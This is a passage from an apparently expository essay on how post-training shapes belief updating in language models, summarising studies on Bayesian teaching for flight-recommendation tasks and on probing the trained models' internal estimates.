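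The tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues attributed to post-training could also make updating uneven, but "no" is the cautious answer only to some questions. For example, it is the hopeful answer to "Will the treatment fail?"

Preference training could teach a model to update faster on bad news about some subjects and on good news about others, just as analysts' incentives can favour low quarterly forecasts and high price targets. Raters might reward caution about a lump that a user has found and encouragement about the user's novel. The two tendencies could cancel out in an average over many subjects, which would then show no asymmetry.

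### Teaching a model to update correctly

Post-training can also improve updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as a flight-booking assistant for simulated customers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. The customer's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time stayed the same, so a good assistant should improve with each round.

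The original models hardly improved at all. The researchers then trained three of them in two ways. "Oracle" training used example conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the customer wanted. Bayesian teaching used the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the customer's earlier choices, and which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the accuracy of recommendations after the fifth round, where guessing would score 33%:

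| Model | Original | Oracle training | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program itself scored 81%. Training on its educated guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, perhaps because the guesses followed from the evidence available at the time. An oracle's first recommendation is always right, but nothing in the conversation explains why, so a model that copies it can't learn how much to conclude from the evidence. The benefit also carried over to other tasks. Gemma had no training on hotels, but its accuracy in recommending them rose from 37% to 66% after Bayesian teaching and to 53% after oracle training.

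The models in these experiments mostly learned by imitation, but Qiu and colleagues got similar results with direct preference optimisation. Preference training is therefore compatible with good updating if the preferred answers are the ones the evidence supports. Training with proper scoring rules has the same aim but needs only the outcomes, whereas Bayesian teaching needs a program that can calculate the right answer.

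Neither study of Bayesian teaching tested good and bad news, and a customer's preference for morning flights is neutral information. Training a model to copy a teacher that weighs evidence evenly should reduce an asymmetry, but the model might learn to update well on flights and still be too reassuring about people's health. Researchers could check for this by running the component test described earlier, which has a known accuracy of three in four, before and after training.

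A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), examined the trained Gemma models. The model trained with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice, giving that option an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. The oracle-trained model showed a weaker preference for the second choice over the last when it disagreed, with averages of 48% and 26%.

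The researchers then used simple statistical models, called probes, to estimate the customer's preferences from each model's internal activity. The estimates from the Bayesian-taught model were closer to the Bayesian program's than those from the oracle-trained model. The oracle-trained model also made poorer use of its information about the customer, since its internal activity held more than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the Bayesian-taught model's internal estimates improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the Bayesian-taught model's.

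Tsvilodub and colleagues' method could show whether a good-news asymmetry is present in the model's internal updates or only in its stated ones. In the calculations above, the reward changes only which answer the model gives, so a probe should find equal internal updates on good and bad news even when the stated updates are unequal. If the internal updates were unequal too, the training would have changed more than the choice of answer, and correcting the final number would not remove the whole bias.
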